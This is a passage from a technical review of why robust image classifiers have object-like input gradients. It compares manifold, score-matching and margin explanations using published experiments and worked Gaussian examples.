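The first term is a gradient-norm penalty. The second is low when the log density curves downwards around each data point, so that real images sit on peaks. Suppose the data are numbers with mean 0 and variance v, and the model's log density is −ax²/2 plus a constant. The objective is then ½a²v − a, which is lowest at a = 1/v, where the model's variance matches the data's. With the gradient-norm term alone, the minimum would be at a = 0, where the density is flat.

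The exact trace takes too much computation in a large network, so Srinivas and Fleuret replaced it with (2/σ²) times the average of fᵢ(x + v) − fᵢ(x) over small random noise v, where i is the correct class. This needs only one more pass through the network. With finitely many images, the model can also keep lowering the objective by placing an ever sharper spike on each one. Adding noise to the inputs, the usual remedy for this collapse, did not help, so Srinivas and Fleuret added a small penalty on the square of the trace.

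Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained normally, the second added score matching as a loss term, and the third added a penalty on the norm of the logit gradient. The fourth used "anti-score-matching", which raises the trace up to a ceiling and so worsens the implicit density. To compare the implicit densities, they started from random inputs and followed each network's logit gradient uphill. The GAN-test score is the share of the resulting images that a separately trained classifier assigns to the intended class.

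| Training | Accuracy on test images (%) | GAN-test score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

None of the images were realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were smoother and less noisy. The logit gradients at real images looked most like the objects for these two networks and were noisiest for the anti-score-matched one.

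As a numerical check, Srinivas and Fleuret ran a pixel-perturbation test in which they set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy the network kept. The more common version of the test measures the change in the logit, but they avoided it because that change is just a log ratio of implicit densities. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were best at finding dispensable pixels, and those from the anti-score-matched network were worst.

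A robust network might stay accurate whichever pixels are deleted, so a repeat of the test used the ordinary network for every prediction. The order stayed the same, and the score-matched network's gradients located the ordinary network's dispensable pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This rules out robustness to deletion as the explanation, but suggests that any map that marks the object scores well on the test, whether or not it describes the network in question.

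The experiment shows that logit gradients can get much better or worse while accuracy changes by only a few points. It is weaker evidence that the fit to the data density causes the change. The trace estimate is proportional to the average change in the logit under noise, so anti-score-matching trains the network to give noisy images higher logits than real ones. This worsens the fit to the data density, but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, and the other two accounts would predict worse gradients from the added sensitivity alone.

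### When the simpler penalty wins

Srinivas and Fleuret called it surprising that the gradient-norm penalty beat score matching in the GAN-test. The penalty is one of the two terms in the score-matching objective, and it leaves out the term that puts real images at peaks of the modelled density. If fitting the score better makes gradients object-like, the full objective should do at least as well as the penalty. The result is easier to explain if removing useless sensitivity is what matters, as in the manifold account.

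Problems with the training method might explain this result. The trace estimate is noisy and approximate, and the stabilising term penalises large curvature, which the true density may well have. The score-matched network also lost 5.8 points of accuracy, compared with 1.4 for the gradient penalty, so the added loss term may have been too strong.

An appendix supports this last point. Srinivas and Fleuret tried 20 combinations of the weights on score matching and on the stabilising term. With a hundredth of the original score-matching weight and ten times the original stabilising weight, the network reached a GAN-test score of 85.64% at an accuracy of 75.37%. That score is higher than the gradient penalty's 80.07%, but it is the best of 20 settings, whereas the gradient penalty's score comes from a single setting.

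The same sweep makes the GAN-test look unreliable. At the original score-matching weight, changing the stabilising weight by a factor of ten moved the GAN-test result from 73.39% to 40.72%, while accuracy fell by only one point. The result also did not rise steadily with the score-matching weight, and one of the best results, 82.81%, came at the lowest weight tested. The ranking of score matching and the gradient penalty is therefore unsettled, and so is its value as evidence against the score-matching account. A better comparison would tune both methods equally, match their accuracy, and measure the distance between each network's gradients and an independent estimate of the score function.

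### Why adversarial training might align gradients

Explicit score matching leaves open why adversarial training, which has no density term, would have a similar effect. Pang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. The usual adversarial error compares the network's prediction at a nearby image x′ with the true class probabilities at the original image x. They define a "self-consistent" error that instead uses the true probabilities at x′ itself. Measure the gap between the two sets of probabilities by the sum of the absolute differences over the classes. For a small radius ε, the argument runs as follows:

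1. To first order, the largest increase in the gap within the radius is ε times the length of the gap's gradient. The right measure of length depends on the attack norm. It is the Euclidean length for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of absolute entries for ℓ∞ attacks.
2. Assume that the network gives the most likely class y too little probability and every other class too much. The gap's gradient is then the error in ∇p(y|x) minus the errors for all other classes.
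3. Probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The errors for the other classes therefore sum to minus the error for y, which doubles the total.

The self-consistent error is then approximately the error on unaltered images plus

2ε · E‖∇p(y|x) − ∇p_θ(y|x)‖,

where p_θ is the network's probability. Lowering it pulls the network's gradient towards the true one.

Ordinary adversarial training lowers R, the other error. Pang and colleagues prove that the self-consistent error S satisfies |S − K| ≤ √(2R), where K is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the radius. Adversarial training therefore drives S towards K rather than zero. In a one-dimensional example with known probabilities, the mismatch between the gradients kept shrinking until S had fallen to about K. Further training then smoothed the network too much, and S rose again.

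Pang and colleagues call this analogous to score matching but not identical, because p(y|x) is a probability over classes and does not integrate to 1 over images. The theorem is about probabilities and does not cover g, so it supports at most the weak account.

For most photographs, the theorem also gives no reason for gradients to take the shape of the object. Pang and colleagues note that the assumption in step 2 holds automatically if the true label is certain. But if the label stays certain throughout the permitted radius, the true gradient ∇p(y|x) is zero, and the extra term becomes the gradient-norm penalty 2ε · E‖∇p_θ(y|x)‖, which only makes gradients smaller. This is the usual case because changes too small for a person to notice hardly ever alter what a photograph shows.

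Their result for noise training is more surprising, because a little noise adds a term to the loss that is lowest when the log-probability gradient points in the opposite direction to the class score. Near real images, the class score points back towards them, and a network that classifies noisy images well should not lose confidence as noise moves an image away from the original. This describes only the first-order effect of small noise, not the optimum of noise training at a given σ. Pang and colleagues add that the alignment can't be perfect in either direction, because the gradients of p(i|x) sum to zero across the classes, while the gradients of the class densities, weighted by class frequency, sum to the gradient of p(x).

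They also tried to train directly on the true gradient, using a score network to estimate sᵢ(x) and ∇log p(x) and taking the difference. The estimates generated good images but were too variable for training a classifier. Ganz and colleagues, however, later trained on score-based gradient targets.

### Energy-based readings

Several groups describe the same density through its energy, which is minus the log density up to a constant. The joint energy is E(x, y) = −f_y(x), and the marginal energy E(x) is minus the logarithm of Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)). The cross-entropy loss equals E(x, y) − E(x). Adding g to every logit lowers both energies by g and leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine the marginal energy.

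Grathwohl and colleagues explicitly trained the density model implied by a classifier's logits. Their joint energy-based model, JEM, draws samples by stepping along its own score with added noise. Training then raises the energy of these samples and lowers that of real images. They noted that adversarial training is similar, since it also uses input gradients to construct images and then updates the weights to counteract them.

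Zhu, Ma and colleagues worked out this comparison in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021). In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the attack raised an image's joint energy and the weight update lowered it, which left the energy low and flat around the data. The updates did not consistently raise or lower the marginal energy. Images generated by following the logit gradient, which omits the marginal energy term, looked better than images generated by following the loss gradient.

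The strong account could explain this improvement, because climbing the true p(x|i) leads to more probable images of a class, while climbing p(i|x) leads only to images that are more certain to belong to it. But a logit gradient with the average class score subtracted could also produce the improvement, since it doesn't shrink when the classifier is certain.

Zhu and colleagues also computed Hyvärinen's objective from logit gradients. They got 6.97 for an ordinary network, 2.83 for an adversarially trained one, 0.330 for JEM and 0.023 for their own method, which combines adversarial and energy-based training. They read lower values as a closer match to the true score. However, a network with constant logits, whose gradients are all zero, would get 0, and a perfect match would get minus half the average squared length of the true score. If the reported values are accurate, the gradients of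 all four networks were further from the true score than a vector of zeros. The fall from 6.97 to 2.83 may therefore mean only that adversarial training made the gradients smaller.

A good density model also need not be a robust classifier. JEM had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 38.4 on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.9 for Zhu and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier (lower is better), but it classified only 6.11% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. A model like JEM would make a useful test because the strong account predicts that it has object-like logit gradients even though it isn't robust.

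Later work studies how smooth the energy is. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) found that the more robust a classifier is, the less an attack changes its marginal energy, and that this holds for all the top models on a standard robustness benchmark. *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025), by the same group, found that this energy change shifts abruptly during training when a network starts to overfit to the attacks. Penalizing the energy change reduced the overfitting.

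These results show that robust training flattens the implicit density near real images, but a flatter density is not necessarily more accurate. The density of real photographs should fall steeply as noise is added, so an accurate marginal energy would rise steeply away from the image manifold. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) similarly describes the aim of energy-based training as assigning low energy to training data and high energy to low-density inputs such as adversarial images. Adversarial training, however, lowers the joint energy of adversarial images. The energy measurements are therefore at least as consistent with a general loss of sensitivity as with a better model of the data.

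## What does the margin account claim?

The margin account starts from the distance between the images and the classifier's decision boundary, whereas the manifold and score-matching accounts describe the gradient in terms of the data. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) proposed that a larger distance makes the gradient line up with the image, and proved this for simple classifiers. Later work also appeals to margins, but "margin" has three meanings in this literature, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

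### Three quantities called margin

- The input-space margin, as before, is an image's distance from the decision boundary.
- The logit margin is the predicted class's logit minus the next largest logit.
- The normalised margin is the logit margin after rescaling all the network's weights to a combined length of 1.

In the two-pixel example, the cat logit is 3x₁ + x₂ and the dog logit is x₁ + 2x₂, so the picture (0.8, 0.4) has a logit margin of 2.8 − 1.6 = 1.2. The boundary is the line 2x₁ = x₂, which is 1.2/√5, or 0.54, from the picture. The four weights have a combined length of √15, and dividing the logit margin by this length gives a normalised margin of 0.31. Doubling every weight doubles the logit margin but leaves the distance and the normalised margin unchanged. A network can therefore lower its training loss by raising its logit margins without moving its boundary.

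Etmann and colleagues use the input-space margin. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) also uses it, and compares the gradient at an image with the direction of the nearest boundary. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) uses the normalised margin. Walker and colleagues, in their work on sparse data, use the input-space margin of the linear function that matches the network near an image.

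### When distance to the boundary equals alignment

Take a linear classifier with two classes that predicts by the sign of ⟨x, g⟩, the dot product of the image x with a fixed vector g. The input gradient is then g everywhere. Etmann and colleagues derive the input-space margin as follows:

1. Adding a change e to the image alters the output by ⟨e, g⟩. To flip the prediction, this has to oppose ⟨x, g⟩ and exceed it in size.
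2. Among all changes of a given length, one parallel to g alters the output most, by ‖e‖‖g‖.
3. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length |⟨x, g⟩| / ‖g‖.

This length, which Etmann and colleagues call the alignment, equals ‖x‖ |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the image x and the gradient. For a given image, the margin is largest when the gradient is a multiple of the image, and so looks exactly like the image or its negative.

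A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so the gradient can't resemble every image. A network of ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) for an input z, can have different gradients at different images. If the units have no bias terms (constants added to their inputs), multiplying every pixel by a positive number a multiplies every logit by a, so f(ax) = a f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to a, at a = 1, gives ⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩ = f(x).

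With several classes, let h be the predicted class's logit minus a rival's. If the network is linear from x to the decision boundary, the input-space margin is the smallest value of h(x)/‖∇h(x)‖ over all rivals. Since h(x) = ⟨x, ∇h(x)⟩, each ratio equals |⟨x, ∇h(x)⟩| / ‖∇h(x)‖, as in the linear case. The gradient ∇h is the difference of two logit gradients, and with two classes it is parallel to the log-probability gradient in the weak score account.

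Most networks do have bias terms, and then h(x) = ⟨x, ∇h⟩ + β, where β is the sum of every bias times the derivative of h with respect to it. The identity becomes a bound:

h/‖∇h‖ ≤ |⟨x, ∇h⟩| / ‖∇h‖ + |β| / ‖∇h‖.

A large margin therefore requires strong alignment or a large bias term, and a network with a large enough bias term can be robust with no alignment. Strong alignment doesn't guarantee a large margin either, because β can cancel ⟨x, ∇h⟩. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) cites the bound to support training a network's gradients to match a teacher's saliency maps. The paper's CIFAR-10 network kept 59.6% accuracy under a 20-step attack, but the bound doesn't explain this, because better alignment raises the upper limit on the margin without necessarily raising the margin itself.

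People usually plot the gradient of a single logit. To cover this case, Etmann and colleagues add another term to the bound, ‖x‖ times the distance between the single-logit gradient and ∇h after both are rescaled to length 1. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph with a typical pixel value of 0.5, ‖x‖ is about 194, so an angle of one degree between the two gradients adds 3.4 to the bound. This can exceed the whole margin. Wang and colleagues found an average distance to the boundary of about 2.6 for an ImageNet network trained against ℓ2 attacks of radius 3.

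A further calculation from these figures, which is not a published result, suggests that the identity requires very little alignment between gradient and image. A margin of 2.6 and an image length of 194 give a cosine of 0.013, against a typical 0.003 for a random direction. Even if the identity held exactly, only 0.02% of the gradient's squared length would have to lie along the image. Subtracting the average colour first would change these figures too little to matter here. So if the gradient of a robust ImageNet network looks like a bird, the identity can't be the main reason. The identity requires more alignment for MNIST digits, which have a length of about 9 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A margin of 2.4 then requires a cosine of about 0.26.

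### Medians and individual images

Etmann and colleagues tested the account on 16 MNIST networks and on ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on ImageNet at seven strengths of robust training. They penalized the norm of the loss gradient during training. For 1,000 validation images per network, they estimated the input-space margin with three attacks and with the formula h/‖∇h‖.

On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median margin, whichever estimate they used. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off. Across individual images within a network, alignment and margin were highly correlated in the MNIST network they show, but not visibly correlated in any of the ImageNet networks.

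The formula for the margin agreed closely with the distances found by the strongest attack on both datasets, so the formula is not at fault. The bias terms explain more. On MNIST, ⟨x, ∇h⟩ made up nearly all of the difference between the logits until the median margin reached about 2.4. Its share then fell below half, at about the point where the alignment levelled off. On ImageNet, the median size of ⟨x, ∇h⟩ grew from about 40% of the median logit difference to almost 100%. Etmann and colleagues suggest that the penalty made these networks more linear, and so closer to the case their proof covers. But the medians could match even if the two quantities differed on every image.

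The paper's own explanation of the rising ImageNet median is statistical. The signed values of ⟨x, g⟩/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the predicted class's logit, had a median of about zero. The median alignment, which is the median of their absolute values, therefore measures their spread. If the signed values follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation 1 in one network and 3 in a more robust one, the median alignment is 0.67 in the first and 2.0 in the second. It rises with robustness even if, within each network, an image's margin is unrelated to its alignment.

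A signed median of zero is also a problem for the proposed mechanism. In a bias-free network, ⟨x, g⟩ would equal the predicted class's logit, which is the largest logit and normally positive. In the ImageNet networks, ⟨x, g⟩ was negative for about half the images, so the gradients for those images pointed partly away from the image.

The spread could widen for reasons unrelated to the boundary. The dot product of x with a random unit vector in d dimensions has typical size ‖x‖/√d. If the vector is random within a k-dimensional subspace that contains x, the typical size is ‖x‖/√k. Confining the gradient to such a subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions would raise the typical alignment tenfold, even if the gradient were otherwise random. Photographs consist largely of smooth variation in brightness and colour, so a training method that only made gradients smoother would have a similar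 effect. The rising ImageNet median therefore fits the manifold account at least as well as the margin account, though this calculation is not from the published work.

### The gradient as a boundary normal

The boundary of a ReLU network consists of many flat pieces, each with a normal, the direction at right angles to it. In an ordinary network, the gradient changes so quickly that its value at an image may not match the normal of any nearby piece. Wang and colleagues argue that robust networks have smoother boundaries, so the gradient at the image approximates the normal of the nearest piece.

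Their Proposition 1 makes this precise. Let x′ be the nearest boundary point to x, and n the normal there. Suppose that, within some radius of x that includes x′, the gradient g differs from g(x) by at most λ times the distance from x. Then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖.

The proof takes one line because the appendix sets n equal to g(x′), the gradient of the originally predicted class's logit at the boundary point. But the boundary is where two logits are equal, so its normal is the gradient of their difference. In the two-pixel example, the cat logit's gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, so λ and the bound are both zero, yet the true normal is (2, −1), which is 45 degrees from that gradient. The proposition is therefore about how much the logit gradient changes between the image and the boundary.

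A larger margin makes this bound looser. Robust training increased the average distance to the boundary almost fivefold on ImageNet, so λ had to fall almost fivefold just to keep the bound unchanged. In this version of the account, smoothness explains the object-like gradients, and a larger margin weakens that explanation.

Wang and colleagues measured the gap between g(x) and g(x′) in publicly available ResNet-50 networks. The table combines their results with the cosine distances (1 minus the cosine of the angle) from the slides for their 2022 conference talk.

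| Network | Euclidean gap | Cosine distance | Average distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 8.48 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2-robust (radius 3) | 0.41 | 0.13 | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 59.9 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-robust (radius 0.5) | 1.23 | 0.05 | 1.10 |

Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the gradients behind the gaps of 8.48 and 59.9 must have kept their original lengths. Robust training shortens gradients, which would shrink the gap even if their directions agreed no better than before. Cosine distance ignores length, and it shows that directions do agree better in the robust networks. The typical angle falls from about 44 to 30 degrees on ImageNet and from about 56 to 18 degrees on CIFAR-10. These angles understate the improvement, because the robust gradients hold their direction over a much longer distance. But the Euclidean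 gap on ImageNet fell by a factor of 21 while the cosine distance only halved, so most of the fall in the gap comes from shorter gradients.

For randomized smoothing, Wang and colleagues proved that in a one-layer network the bound on this gap shrinks as the noise level σ grows. They found the same trend in a ResNet-50, but they again measured the Euclidean gap, and averaging over noise also shortens gradients.

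None of this explains why the normal should look like an object. A classifier that used only the brightness of one background pixel would have a perfectly flat boundary, and its gradient would match the normal exactly, but the map would show a single dot.

A localisation test by Wang and colleagues points to the same gap in the explanation. For 1,500 ImageNet pictures, they measured how much of the positive part of the gradient fell inside a box drawn around the object. The share was 47% in the standard network and 60% in the ℓ2-robust one, whether the gradient was taken at the image or at the boundary. If a gradient became object-like by approaching the boundary's normal, the standard network's share should have been higher at the boundary. Robust training seems instead to change what the normal looks like. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single piece of the boundary carries too little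 information, and they get better maps by combining gradients along the line from x′ to x.

Making the margin as large as possible would determine the normal, but its shape would differ slightly from the one that Etmann and colleagues describe. Consider a classifier that gives every picture the label of the nearest training image. Its boundary between a cat picture and the closest dog picture lies halfway, and no classifier that labels both correctly can stay further from both. The normal there is the cat picture minus the dog picture. In a bias-free network, all logits are zero for the all-zero image, so the boundary always passes through that image, and the margin for an image x is largest when the normal is x minus zero, or x itself. On this argument, which is not from the published work, a large margin makes the gradient resemble a difference between two images, and it resembles the image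 itself only if the other image is the all-zero one.

### Maximum margin and adversarial training

Shah and colleagues study a dataset simple enough to work out what the maximum-margin classifier does. In one version, each image has ten pixels. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1, and its sign is the label. All other pixels are zero, so the last five carry no information. The dataset simplifies BlockMNIST, their set of images that pair a digit with an uninformative patch.

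Chizat and Bach show that if gradient descent on a very wide network with one hidden layer converges, it reaches a classifier with the largest possible normalised margin. Shah and colleagues prove that, for this dataset, one such classifier has a gradient that is equally large on all five relevant pixels and zero on the other five, so it does not show which of the five matters in a given image. Networks trained in the standard way had gradients with the same pattern. Maximising the normalised margin is therefore not enough to make a gradient specific to its image.

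Adversarial training has a different limit. If the attacks always find the worst change and training converges, the result maximises the smallest normalised margin over all permitted versions of the training pictures. Shah and colleagues could not compute this classifier, but they conjecture that its output is proportional to the sum, over the five relevant pixels, of

max(3xᵢ − 1, 0) − max(−3xᵢ − 1, 0).

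Each term is zero when its pixel lies between −1/3 and 1/3, so small disturbances to the empty pixels have no effect. In a picture whose third pixel is 1, only the third term is active, so the gradient is zero at every other pixel. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.35 also highlighted only the informative pixel. Most hidden units of an even wider network had negative biases, as in the formula.

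Shah and colleagues state the conjecture for radii close to 0.5, but this range seems wrong. At a radius of 0.4, an attacker can lower the informative pixel to 0.6, where it contributes 0.8, and set the other four relevant pixels to −0.4, where each contributes −0.2. The total is then zero, so the classifier makes mistakes at any larger radius. The constants fit a radius of 1/3. For other radii, a similar formula with a different threshold would still confine the gradient to one pixel.

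The example also fits the link between margin and alignment. The standard classifier in the theorem has an ℓ2 input-space margin of 1/√5, or 0.45, and a cosine of 0.45 between gradient and picture. The conjectured robust classifier has a margin of 0.67 and a cosine of 1. However, these pictures contain only signal, so we can't tell whether a gradient follows the picture or the evidence for the label.

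### When the training data are sparse

Walker and colleagues give conditions under which a network's gradients should copy its training images. Near an image x, they write the network as Jx + b, where each row of the matrix J is the gradient of one logit. The part of a row at right angles to x has no effect on the output at x. If training limits the combined size of J and b at each image, that part uses up some of the limit without lowering the loss. The lowest loss therefore requires every logit gradient to be a multiple of x.

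Their proof that such a classifier is also the most robust requires that |β|/‖∇h‖, the bias term in the bound of Etmann and colleagues, not exceed a fixed limit Λ. The margin then can't exceed ‖x‖ + Λ, and it reaches this value only when ∇h is parallel to the image.

The proof depends on the data being sparse, meaning here that the network can change its loss on one training image without affecting the others. This is plausible for a large network and a few scattered examples, but less so for a million photographs with random crops and flips, because a network can't easily have unrelated gradients at two nearly identical pictures. Walker and colleagues found that more data augmentation reduced the alignment between gradients and images in networks trained on part of MNIST. Among networks robustly trained on CIFAR-10, larger ones showed more alignment for a given amount of data.

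This version of the margin account therefore predicts that, as training data become denser, robust gradients will look less like the images at which they are computed. The score-matching account predicts that they will match the score better, because more data allow a better estimate of the density. A proposed test is to train robust networks of the same size on increasingly large subsets of a dataset, then measure the cosine similarity between the gradient at each held-out image and both the image itself and an independent estimate of the score there.

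## Why do all three accounts predict smoother, more object-like gradients?

A classification problem with three inputs is enough to show how the measures of all three accounts can improve together. The example below is an original calculation, not a published result. It has two equally common classes, + and −. Within each class the inputs are independent and follow bell curves:

| Input | Mean in class + | Mean in class − | Variance |
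|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Distractor | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Thin input | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.0001 |

Each class forms a nearly flat sheet. The sheet is wide along the signal and the distractor, its tangent directions, but has a standard deviation of only 0.01 along the thin input, its off-manifold direction. The thin input represents a pattern of static too faint for a person to see, but it predicts the label very well because the two sheets are ten standard deviations apart along it.

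The optimal classifier predicts + if a weighted sum of the inputs is positive. Each input's weight is proportional to its mean in class + divided by its variance, so the weights are in the ratio (1, 0, 500). This classifier mislabels fewer than one in a million examples.

Noise training with σ = 0.5 adds 0.25 to every variance. The signal's variance rises from 1 to 1.25, and the thin input's from 0.0001 to 0.2501. The optimal weights are now proportional to (0.8, 0, 0.2). The noise is the same in every direction, but it cuts the signal's weight by a fifth and the thin input's weight by a factor of about 2,500. The new weights classify 82% of noisy inputs correctly, while the old ones would classify 54% correctly. On inputs without noise, the new weights are right about 84% of the time.

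### Three measures that rise together

The input gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, so each account's measure is easy to compute. The manifold account's measure is the tangent fraction, and the margin account's is the mean distance to the decision boundary, with misclassified inputs counted as negative. If the classifier has no bias term, the unsigned distance is also the alignment between input and gradient, as Etmann and colleagues showed.

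For the score-matching account, μ denotes the mean of class + and Σ the matrix with the variances on its diagonal. The class scores at x are Σ⁻¹(μ − x) and Σ⁻¹(−μ − x), and their difference is 2Σ⁻¹μ, which equals the gradient of the log odds. With noise, Σ becomes Σ + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, so the gradient becomes the score difference of the smoothed data. The table gives the cosine between each classifier's gradient and the score difference at σ = 0.5.

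| Training noise σ | Tangent fraction | Cosine with smoothed score difference | Mean signed distance | Accuracy without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.24 | 0.05 | over 99.99% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.06 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 84% |

A supporter of any of the three accounts could take this table as confirmation. All three measures rise because the added variance makes the thin input nearly useless and leaves most of the remaining weight on the signal, which is tangent to the sheets, survives smoothing and separates the classes by a large distance.

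The improvement in the score column depends on the reference. If the reference were the score difference of the clean data, which the first classifier already matches perfectly, the cosine would fall from 1 to 0.24. Published comparisons also use smoothed data. For example, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the score at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 1.2 on a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet.

The optimal classifier puts zero weight on the distractor at every noise level because the distractor is independent of both the label and the other inputs. The example therefore doesn't show robust training removing a background. A classifier trained on little data could still put weight on the distractor by chance.

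### The price in accuracy

According to the manifold account, off-manifold sensitivity can shrink without harming classification. In this example, however, the off-manifold direction is the most informative, and accuracy falls by about 16 percentage points when the classifier stops using it. The tangent fraction can therefore rise even when the account's usual reason for the rise doesn't apply.

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) draws the same distinction for linear models. If an attack is confined to directions irrelevant to the label, strong enough adversarial training neutralises it without a trade-off. The trade-off comes from attacks on relevant directions.

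Real images seem to contain informative patterns of this kind. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), researchers slightly altered training images so that a standard network would assign them to a different class, then labelled them with that class. The original class determined the new one, so a network that learned from the images' visible content would misclassify ordinary images. A new network trained on the altered images still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a reduced ImageNet, the figures were 64.4% and 96.6%.

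The new network must have learned from the small alterations, and what it learned carried over to unaltered images. If some of the useful patterns lie off the manifold, which this result doesn't prove, that could explain why the face classifier of Peng and colleagues lost accuracy when they raised its tangent fraction.

### Adversarial training gives the same gradients

Now suppose an attacker can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. The best linear classifier follows from a short derivation, where w is the vector of weights, y is +1 or −1 for the two classes, and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t:

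1. The worst attack lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖. The classifier withstands it if y(w·x) is greater than ε‖w‖.
2. Since y(w·x) follows a bell curve with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw, the accuracy under attack is Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw)).
3. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, so μ − εw/‖w‖ is a positive multiple of Σw. Rescaling w doesn't change any prediction, so we can choose its length to make this multiple 1.
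4. Rearranging gives μ = (Σ + I/λ)w, with 1/λ = ε/‖w‖, and therefore w = (Σ + I/λ)⁻¹μ.

Noise training gives (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ, which is the same vector when 1/λ = σ². When σ = 0.5, the weights are (0.8, 0, 0.2) and their length is 0.82, so the matching radius is ε = σ² × 0.82 = 0.25 × 0.82, or about 0.21.

The result holds even when nonlinear classifiers are allowed. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that for two bell-curve classes with the same covariance, no classifier does better under attack than the best linear one. In their proof, the attacker shifts every member of class + by −z and every member of class − by +z, which brings the classes closer together. The overlap between the shifted classes limits how well any classifier can tell them apart, and a linear classifier reaches that limit. *The Interplay between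 Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) extends the result to classes of unequal frequency. The difference in frequency changes only the bias term, so it does not affect the gradient.

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives the optimal weights, in its simplified statement, as Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the permitted shift that leaves the classes hardest to separate. In the three-input example, z is (0.2, 0, 0.05) to two decimal places. The attacker shifts the thin input by 0.05, which removes almost all of the difference between the classes there, and uses the rest of the shift to weaken the signal. Removing this difference takes a radius of about 0.05, and the gradient changes fastest near that radius. The tangent fraction rises from 0.01 at ε = 0.040, which matches σ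 = 0.02, to 0.61 at ε = 0.063, which matches σ = 0.2.

The derivation maximises accuracy under attack, but people normally train with cross-entropy, which gives weights of the same form. By Stein's lemma, the average of the loss's derivative times the input is a combination of μ and Σw for Gaussian data. Adversarial training and a penalty on the squared length of the logit gradient each add a multiple of w. Setting the sum of these terms to zero again gives w proportional to (Σ + cI)⁻¹μ for some constant c. Switching to cross-entropy changes the radius that matches a given σ, but the set of possible gradient directions stays the same.

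So in this setting, we can't tell from gradient direction whether a classifier was trained with noise, ℓ2 attacks or a gradient-norm penalty, and comparing these methods can't separate the three accounts. Any difference between the methods has to come from nonlinear networks, other data or limits on training.

Three qualifications apply:

- **The attack norm matters.** Under ℓ∞ attacks, each input can move by the full radius independently. Bhagoji and colleagues show, for equal variances, that the attacker then erases every input whose mean is smaller than the radius, and the same holds here because the inputs are independent. A radius of 0.05 makes the thin input's weight exactly zero. Noise training can't do this at any σ, since the thin input's weight never falls below a twentieth of the signal's. In a theory of two-layer networks, Lunk and colleagues find a related effect: ℓ∞ training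 penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which favours gradients with many zeros.
- **The variances have to differ.** If every input had the same variance, adding σ² to each would leave the direction of the gradient unchanged. Robust training would then shorten the gradient without improving its tangent fraction or the mean distance to the boundary.
- **Randomized smoothing is different.** Averaging a linear classifier's logits over noisy inputs doesn't change their gradients at all. Smoothing the standard classifier after training would leave its tangent fraction at 0.002, so the example can't account for the sharper averaged maps of standard networks.

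*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* already used two bell-curve classes to explain why robust gradients look more meaningful. There, the model fits a mean and covariance by maximum likelihood while an ℓ2 attacker makes the data look less likely. The fitted mean stays correct, but the covariance becomes

½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²).

This formula differs from Σ + I/λ, but it also adds proportionally the most to the directions with the least variance. With 1/λ = 0.25, it gives weights of about (0.69, 0, 0.20) in the three-input example. The paper proves that robust fitting improves the worst-case alignment between the gradient and the line connecting the class means.

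This only partly explains the gradients for photographs. The difference between the average cat picture and the average dog picture is a blur. The gradient has to change with the input to show the outline of a particular bird.

### The same pictures, for different reasons

Each account can explain the main observations about real networks. The table gives the reasons in brief.

| Observation | Manifold account | Score-matching account | Margin account |
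|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother maps with less static | Static is off-manifold, so the network loses sensitivity to it | Smoothing removes fine structure from the log density | The gradient lines up with the image, and photographs are mostly smooth |
| Visible edges | Real images vary in the position and shape of outlines | The score resembles a denoiser's correction, which has edges | The gradient copies edges from the image |
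| Focus on the object | The signal manifold excludes the background | Background entries cancel in the difference of class scores | The gradient resembles a difference between images, so a shared background cancels |
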